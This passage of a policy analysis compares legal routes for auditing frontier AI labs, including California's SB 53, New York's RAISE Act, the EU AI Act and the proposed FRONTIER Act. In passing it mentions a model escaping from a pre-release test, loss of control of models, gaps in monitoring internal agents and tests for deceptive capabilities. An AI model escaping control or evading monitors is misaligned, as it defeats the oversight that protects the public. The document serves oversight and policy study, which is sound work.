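Amendments to New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, brought it close to California's law. The act gives labs only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an AI office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks. However, the act does not appear to give the new office anything like a bank examiner's right to look into all of a company's affairs.

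Legislators in both states had considered compulsory audits. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to get a yearly third-party audit from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A draft of SB 53 required yearly audits from 2030, and an early version of the RAISE Act also required yearly audits, but legislators removed both requirements before the final votes. They kept the duty to disclose outside evaluation, which costs a lab much less than an audit.

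These duties may not last either. Members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws, and a federal statute could do so without replacing them.

### External evaluation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest rules for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. Providers of such models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The act's binding articles don't require providers to use outside evaluators.

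The general-purpose AI code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. A company that signs its safety chapter promises to have qualified independent evaluators test each model the chapter covers, in addition to its own tests. The company may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It may also skip external testing if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Few organisations do this work, so the second exception could become important.

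Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office any available reports by those evaluators, who still decide whether to publish their findings. At least once a year, each signatory must assess whether it followed its own safety framework and record where it did not.

The code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and xAI accepted the safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way. The code has more force than the White House accord because a company that abandons it still has to satisfy the law. But the external evaluation it calls for is mostly model testing. It does not require the kind of access METR has at Anthropic, which allows outsiders to work among the company's staff and check how it runs its internal agents.

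Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules in several ways:

- It can demand documents and information from the provider.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through an interface or to the source code. It can do this when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks.
- It can require the provider to comply with the act or reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
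- It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information or refuses access.

The largest possible fine is

maximum fine = the greater of 3% × T and €15 million

where T is the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For a lab with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times the most that California can seek for a single violation.

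The experts the Commission can appoint are the closest thing in current law to an outside AI auditor with legal backing. The lab does not choose them or control their access, but they serve only for a particular evaluation.

The act also has a potentially important exception for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The code expects signatories to manage risks during development too, but a company under investigation could argue that the Commission has no authority over an unreleased model that escapes from a test. Much of the case for embedded evaluators concerns the period before release.

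### How a voluntary promise can gain legal force

SB 53 offers the most direct route. A lab chooses what to put in its framework, but breaking a promise it publishes there violates state law. If Anthropic promised in its framework to give METR continuing access to its risk team's tools, then withdrew that access while the promise stood, the attorney general could sue. But Anthropic could legally remove the promise first, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law therefore gives labs a reason to promise less, or to make promises that nobody can prove they broke.

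The law on deceptive statements covers promises that a company makes elsewhere. The FTC can act if a statement would mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company didn't intend to deceive them. For a first offence it usually obtains an order instead of a fine, but breaking that order can lead to a very large fine, as it did for Facebook in 2019. State laws work similarly, and California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on one. These laws work well against a specific false claim, such as "an independent auditor reviews every model", but not against a promise to "aim to" hold a meeting or to take safety seriously, because nobody can show that such a statement was untrue. Enforcement also depends on an agency being willing to bring the case.

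Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Under securities law, buyers in such an offering can sue over a materially misleading registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For most other statements, investors must show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the opinion's basis. Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" appeared in a Risk Report, but a similar sentence in a prospectus would be open to that kind of challenge.

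Warnings to investors can also lead to lawsuits. Anthropic's prospectus mentions "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball notes, and disclosing a risk normally protects a company. But in 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to proceed against Facebook over its warning that someone could misuse users' data, because Cambridge Analytica had already done so. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. If Anthropic had already met that threshold, as Ajeya Cotra concluded, an investor could cite the Facebook ruling. Anthropic would have a reasonable answer, since METR found that the data could support either conclusion.

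The larger weakness is that securities law compensates investors for losses, while a model may endanger everyone else. Skipping safety tests might make a lab worth more to its shareholders for years.

Contracts are flexible but private. METR could sue if Anthropic broke a written promise of access, but it would struggle to show much financial loss, and the public, which has the most at stake, is not a party to the agreement. A large customer has more leverage because it can stop paying. The federal government could make an independent audit a condition of its AI contracts, though the accord does not do so. A lab that knowingly lied about the audit to get paid could then owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act, and a private whistleblower could bring the case and keep part of the money.

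Directors also have legal duties. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, and Delaware's courts expect a board to make a good-faith effort to learn about the company's most serious risks and not to ignore clear warnings. In 2019 the state's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people, because the board seemed to have no system for monitoring food safety. An auditor's report to a lab's board committee could count as a clear warning. But these suits are hard to win, and only shareholders can bring them.

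### One disputed finding under each regime

Suppose a lab promises in its published framework that software will monitor the work of every AI agent inside the company. An embedded auditor discovers that for two weeks the software did not cover agents in cybersecurity tests, and concludes that the lab broke its policy. The lab replies that the promise applies only to agents doing ordinary work. Nobody was harmed, and the lab has not yet released the model.

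| Regime | Who must hear of the finding | Who can act | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The board committee | The lab | None stated |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody outside, unless it is a reportable incident | The attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody outside, unless it is a reportable incident | The attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
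| EU AI Act | The AI Office, if it asks or the incident is serious | The Commission | Required changes; fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| Deceptive statements law | Nobody | The FTC and state attorneys general | A court or agency order; sometimes penalties |
| Securities law | Investors, if silence would make other statements misleading | The SEC and investors | Damages and penalties |

Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, which should make sure the lab fixes any problem. But if the directors accept the lab's reading of its own policy, the lab doesn't have to fix anything. Neither the White House nor the task force has a stated role in the dispute, though either could contact the lab.

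In California, a judge can interpret the lab's framework and decide whether the lab followed it. The lab could not claim good faith as a defence, because that defence covers misleading statements, not a failure to follow the framework. The maximum penalty might be $1 million, or $14 million if the judge counted each day as a separate violation. The lab could also rewrite the sentence in its framework the following week to clearly exclude cybersecurity tests.

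However, the attorney general first has to learn of the violation, and the auditor has no duty to tell the state. SB 53 protects a lab's own safety staff if they report a violation to the attorney general, but METR's evaluators are not the lab's employees and do not appear to have this protection. If the auditor's contract lets the lab remove confidential details, the published report might mention only "a temporary gap in monitoring". That could still prompt a subpoena if someone in the attorney general's office reads it and understands its importance.

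The Commission has stronger tools, but its authority is least certain before release. After release, it could ask for the lab's yearly assessment of its own framework, compare that with the monitoring logs and send in its own experts. It would use any discrepancy as evidence that the lab had failed to manage systemic risk as the act requires, rather than fine the lab just for breaking a company policy. A misleading answer to the Commission would be a separate offence.

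The finding also changes the lab's position under securities law. Before the auditor's report, executives might honestly have believed that the software covered everything. If they later repeat that claim to investors without mentioning the dispute, it is much easier to argue that they knew it was misleading. An audit can therefore give a voluntary promise some legal force even if the lab doesn't have to obey the auditor. It also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep findings out of writing, or to hire the auditor through a law firm and claim that the report is confidential legal advice.

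Accountants face a stricter rule. Under a 1995 amendment to the Securities Exchange Act, an accounting firm that finds a probable illegal act at a listed company must normally tell the company's management and make sure the audit committee knows. If the act has a material effect on the accounts and the company does not take proper action, the firm may have to report this to the full board. The company then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it does not, the firm must send the SEC its report by the next business day, even if it resigns.

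An AI evaluator has no comparable duty. It has at most a narrow right to speak, because an SEC rule bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities law violation to the agency. A METR staff member could rely on this rule if a lab had misled investors about its monitoring, but not if the lab had left its agents unmonitored and told investors nothing.

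## Proposals for a permanent auditor with legal powers

No U.S. federal law requires an AI lab to admit a permanent auditor. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make the largest labs hire permanent auditors licensed by the government, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that threatens an imminent catastrophe. Other proposals would place government inspectors inside labs, grade private audits by rigour, create a public board to inspect the auditors, or require approval before a lab trains or releases a model. The proposals differ most in what happens when a lab rejects a finding.

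### When breaking a promise pays

The expected-loss formula for companies under a monitor also applies to AI labs. A lab that cares only about money will break a safety commitment when its gain, G, exceeds that loss:

G > p × q × L

Here p is the chance of detection, q is the chance that detection leads to a consequence, and L is the lab's loss from that consequence.

Suppose a lab can earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model before it finishes the tests it promised. An auditor would detect the breach 80% of the time, but only 10% of detected breaches lead to a consequence, which costs the lab $500 million. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × $500 million, or $40 million, so the lab can expect to come out $60 million ahead by breaking its promise.

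A perfect auditor would raise the lab's expected loss to only $50 million, half of the $100 million it gains from a breach. If half of detected breaches brought a consequence, the original auditor would raise the expected loss to $200 million. With this auditor, the lab stops profiting once more than 25% of detected breaches bring a consequence.

The model describes only the hardest case, a lab that would rather not comply. Some breaches are honest errors, like the configuration mistake that led Anthropic to reward an AI model for what it wrote in its reasoning. A bigger fine would not have prevented that mistake, but an auditor might have found it sooner. Staff under pressure to meet a release date may also skip a test without anyone weighing the company's gains and losses. A published finding can hurt a lab's reputation with customers and employees even if no authority acts. Auditing also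 helps a company that wants to keep its promises, as when METR found previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring.

### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

In a second experiment in Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at one group of plants (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly.

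The researchers attribute this result to poor targeting of the extra visits. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while the worst could receive ten. The extra visits were assigned at random and went mostly to plants that were not extreme polluters, and the earlier audit experiment had shown that the regulator seldom punished small violations. In the model's terms, the visits raised p mainly where q was close to zero.

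In simulations, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate is less certain than the experimental result because it depends on their model of how the regulator behaves. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Detection still matters, but more visits do little unless inspectors can go where they suspect a problem and someone acts on what they find. Fixed scopes like those in OpenAI's pilot make it harder for auditors to investigate where they suspect a problem.

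### Government inspectors inside labs

Some researchers want governments to supervise AI labs much as they supervise banks and nuclear plants. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that regulators would need broad rights to information, continuous monitoring instead of visits at fixed intervals, and staff who come to know one company very well. It describes having inspectors live on site as only one possible feature of such a system.

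Leicht's *Send Them In* proposes two kinds of access. After an incident, the government should be able to send someone into the lab to report on what happened and what needs to change. It should also have a few people from an outside organisation there permanently, who could read the company's Slack messages, examine logs and ask to speak to executives. Leicht prefers overseeing the whole company to overseeing single models, because many of the worst risks come from decisions made long before there is a product to test, such as how to set up a training run.

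Labs would need a strong reason to let supervisors in. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* suggests a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model above a threshold of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision. A lab that shut out its supervisors would then lose the right to train its next large model, a much harsher penalty than a fine of a few million dollars.

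Supervisors could also set requirements for each lab as they learned more, so supervision could start before the field agrees on a general standard. But they could make mistakes or favour some labs over others, and they would know less than the labs. GovAI responds that governments already supervise industries that have more expertise than they do, including aviation, nuclear power and drugs. Those regulators took decades to build their knowledge, though, and the Federal Reserve's experience with Silicon Valley Bank shows that even well-established supervisors may not act on what they know.

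### Levels of assurance for private audits

A private audit can range from reading a company's documents to searching its systems for signs of deception. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
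| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced labs |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
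| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Auditors would check a company's claims and compare its systems and practices with its policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover misuse of models, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Depending on the assurance level, they could see how a lab trains its models and allocates computing power, and interview its staff. METR's access at Anthropic seems close to what AAL-2 requires, although its first report covered a much narrower subject.

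One of the proposal's best ideas is that each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer held. For example, if the lab launched a new kind of agent, a finding that monitoring software covers every agent would lapse until someone checked again. Auditors would combine automated monitoring with periodic deep reviews and extra reviews after serious incidents.

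A company would still choose its auditor, under rules meant to stop it from shopping for a lenient one. It could publish a redacted report and give the full version to its board and, in some cases, to regulators. But an assurance level measures the quality of the audit, not the safety of the lab, so a lab could undergo an excellent AAL-2 audit, receive an alarming report and carry on. Brundage and colleagues hope that government buyers and insurers will demand audits, which would give labs a commercial reason to accept them. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment and would gain from that demand, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

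### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed private regulators for AI in 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules quickly, and that when they leave the details to industry, companies make choices about public values that voters should control.

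In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a low rate of accidents. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes, and it audits them. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, which can write requirements, monitor compliance and punish violations. The regulators compete by developing better methods.

Competition could also make these regulators worse, because a company will prefer one that is cheap and undemanding. The earlier Gujarat experiment showed the same problem among pollution auditors. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results and withdrawing licences. That works better for frequent events, such as fraudulent payments, than for catastrophes that may happen once or never, because a lenient regulator could have a perfect record for years.

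*Both eyes open* (2023) models this market mathematically and warns that the wrong incentives could easily undermine it. If governments reward private regulators only for catching unsafe companies, companies will adjust their behaviour to the regulators' effort, and regulators will have little reason to improve their methods. The paper recommends rewarding regulators by default, except when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. But this requires the government to be able to find such behaviour itself.

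### California's SB 813 and other state schemes

California has passed a mild version of licensing. The first version would have protected developers from civil liability for harm if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified their model (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). A later version would have had a state commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee).

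The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no longer includes either idea. It became law on 9 September, three days before Amodei proposed embedded evaluators. By January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. A designated IVO may accept payment at market rates from the companies it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result.

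The law explicitly makes hiring an IVO voluntary, so it changes very little for a lab that would rather not know what an audit would find. Each IVO must report yearly to the state on its methods, governance and funding, but not on what it found at any lab. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company was audited under a recognised standard is relevant but does not decide the case. This is better than immunity, because a court can still examine what the audit found and what the company did about it.

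Connecticut offers a slightly stronger incentive. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a pilot under which the state may approve up to five IVOs, whose certification would help companies in court but not fully protect them. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

The article's main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. This would work well for harms that insurers can afford to cover, but less well for a disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, since an insurer could not lose more than the policy limit or its own assets.

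### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American design is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026 with four other members. Under the bill, a large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. A very large developer, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a licensed IVO to assess continuously whether its precautions are adequate. These assessments would extend to models that only the lab's own staff use.

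The lab would choose and pay its IVO, but it would have to provide any records, systems and staff reasonably necessary for the assessment. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The bill then sets out what happens to the findings:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the lab and, at the same time, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.
2. Within 14 days, the lab tells the IVO what it will do about the recommended corrections.
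3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab sends the government a summary with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.
5. If federal or participating state officials think a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary can compare it with the original.
6. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

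The secretary could then restrict the development, release or internal use of the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

These rules would fix several weaknesses of the current arrangements. The lab would not see the report before the government did, and someone other than the lab could judge the lab's redactions. The bill also requires the lab to report any loss of control of a model within 72 hours, even if no one died or was injured. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as a reportable incident.

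The bill's largest gap concerns problems that are worse than an ordinary weakness but short of an imminent catastrophe. The lab must respond to a recommended correction, but the bill sets no penalty for refusing to make it. The bill calls for regulations on when corrections become mandatory, so the Under Secretary could close this gap later. Until then, an IVO could report the same serious problem every six months, much as supervisors kept reporting problems at Silicon Valley Bank.

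The fines for other violations could also be too small. In the earlier example, the lab gained $100 million and the auditor detected 80% of breaches. Even if half of those led to a fine, the fine would have to reach $250 million to cancel the gain. At $1 million a day, a violation would have to last 250 days to draw a fine that large.

Another difficulty is the bill's standard, which requires an IVO to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model brings $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion and the model could pass, even though many people would not accept a 1% chance of such a disaster. The benefits might also go mostly to the company and its customers, while everyone shared the risk.

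An IVO could lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification and wrote model legislation for it, praised this power to revoke licences and the freedom verifiers would have to improve their methods. The rule gives IVOs a good reason to put warnings in writing. It may also tempt them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the important ones harder to notice.

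LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill still in committee after its referral on 23 July. It will lapse in early January 2027 when the current Congress ends, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

### A board that inspects the auditors

American accounting had a similar problem with auditors who went easy on their clients. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to write auditing standards, inspect accounting firms and punish bad work. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget and rules. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund most of its work.

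Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This nonprofit would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It might, for example, check whether METR's unredacted working papers supported the conclusion that Anthropic's pace had doubled. A second group of experts could then examine the evidence without publishing it, which would deal with one of the worst effects of redaction.

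The accounting board's record is mixed. In its 2023 inspections, 46% of the audits it reviewed had serious deficiencies. The board seeks out risky audits, so the overall rate was probably lower, but the figure shows that two decades of inspection had not made careful work routine. The accounting firm KPMG hired former board employees who helped it learn which of its audits the board planned to inspect, and it reviewed those audits in advance. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

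An AI board would hire from an even smaller group of experts, so it would need strict limits on staff moving between the board and the auditors. It would also have power only over auditors, so it could not act if METR did excellent work and Anthropic ignored it.

### Approval before training or release

The strictest designs forbid a lab to proceed until someone approves. Approval can apply to training, as in GovAI's proposal, or to release.

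Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and the SEC supervises. Labs would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The White House was reportedly reviewing a proposal also based on FINRA.

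*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft Senate bill that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. The commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). This would put the burden of proof on the lab, as the Huawei board did when it withheld assurance. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the Senate talks had stalled by the end of the month.

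OpenAI's plan for federal law is weaker. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that under it the evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed evaluator will approve models it has not finished testing, but if it counts as refusal, the government can stop a lab by doing nothing. A safer rule would allow the evaluator one short extension, which it would have to justify in writing.

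Delaying a release is expensive for labs. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* points out that a lab recovers much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, a 30-day review uses up about a sixth of it. An embedded auditor could shorten the wait by doing most of the work during development. Approval at release also comes too late to prevent harm from internal use. If approval were required before training, the model would not exist yet, so the auditor could check only the lab's plans, security and monitoring.

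The disputed finding from the previous section, about a two-week gap in monitoring that the lab says its policy allowed, shows how the designs differ in practice.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | What happens if the lab rejects the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Resident government inspectors | The government | The supervisor decides and can order a change |
| Assurance levels | The lab | The auditor reports it; buyers, insurers or regulators may react |
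| California's SB 813 | The lab, if it wants one | Nothing, unless someone later sues over harm |
| FRONTIER Act | The lab, among licensed IVOs | The government learns of it and can sue if the lab broke its framework |
| Board for auditors | The lab, among accredited auditors | The board can check the auditor's work, but not order the lab to act |
| Approval before training or release | Depends on the design | The lab may have to wait until it fixes the gap |

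### Objections to legal powers

Labs worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Every additional person with access adds some risk, but six auditors would add little at a company where thousands of employees already have access. Other industries manage this risk with confidentiality agreements and restricted rooms. The FRONTIER Act would let labs impose reasonable security rules on IVOs and would exempt reports sent to the government from freedom of information requests. Government files holding every lab's secrets would be a bigger target, so regulators should leave the most sensitive material at the labs and read it there.

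A second worry is that legal powers would give the government control of AI. A president could block a critic's model and approve a friend's. But officials already have informal influence over releases. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases on criteria it had not specified. The FRONTIER Act would require a written finding, set time limits and let labs go to court. It would also make this process the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a statute could therefore reduce the government's arbitrary power, but it wouldn't remove the danger, because the president can fire the secretary who makes the decision.

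Some critics think the science is too immature for legal standards. The Institute for Security and Technology made this complaint about OpenAI's plan, which specified how it would override state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depends on. The objection is strong against a law that requires auditors to certify a model as safe, but much weaker against one that requires them to check whether monitoring ran or whether the lab completed its promised tests. Legislators could begin with those checks and add judgements about the models' behaviour as methods improve.

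Finally, American law does not bind labs in China. The FRONTIER Act would cover foreign developers that do business in the United States, but American auditors could not enter a laboratory in Beijing without permission. Hadfield and Clark suggest that private regulators could work in several countries, with governments recognising one another's tests. In September Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. According to Curi, some people thought this unlikely because competition is so fierce. Foreign competition is a serious argument against long delays to releases, but a weaker one against inspections, which need not slow a lab down much.

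### Voluntary auditors first, or a law first

The argument for starting with voluntary auditors is mostly practical. Auditors need experience before anyone can write sensible rules for them, and METR's first months at Anthropic have shown which types of access and redaction cause problems. Small steps are also politically easier. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state laws through June 2026, found that modest bills close to existing industry practice had passed while the strictest ones had failed. A White House official told Curi that "these people are not 12-year-olds", defending the companies' ability to govern themselves.

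Opponents answer that voluntary access goes only as far as the companies allow. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory, independent audits, safety standards set by the government, and for states to keep the right to go further. Henry Papadatos, director of the research group SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' openness was good but rested only on "their goodwill".

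ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes a compromise in which the government would check labs itself at first, because a market of independent private auditors does not exist yet. It would then gradually hand the work to approved private organisations while keeping the authority to act. This order makes sense if the main problem is that labs choose their own auditors, but less sense if the government cannot hire enough experts, since much of the experience of working inside labs is now at METR, Apollo Research and a few similar organisations.

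Timing is the strongest reason to use both voluntary and legally required auditors. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write licensing rules, and the largest labs would then have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. Even if the government issued that licence as soon as the rules were written, the deadline could fall about 18 months after the bill became law. In September 2026, Amodei feared that agents like those in the July incident could cause enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. Only voluntary auditors could be at work in the labs that soon.

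Embedded evaluators need protection before the full system is ready. Congress could pass a short law requiring labs that have them to keep them until licensed auditors take over, to preserve their unredacted reports and to show those reports to a regulator on request. Overriding state laws before the federal duties begin would be a mistake. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. If that ban took effect before the federal duties did, labs could spend a year or more with fewer legal obligations than they have now.
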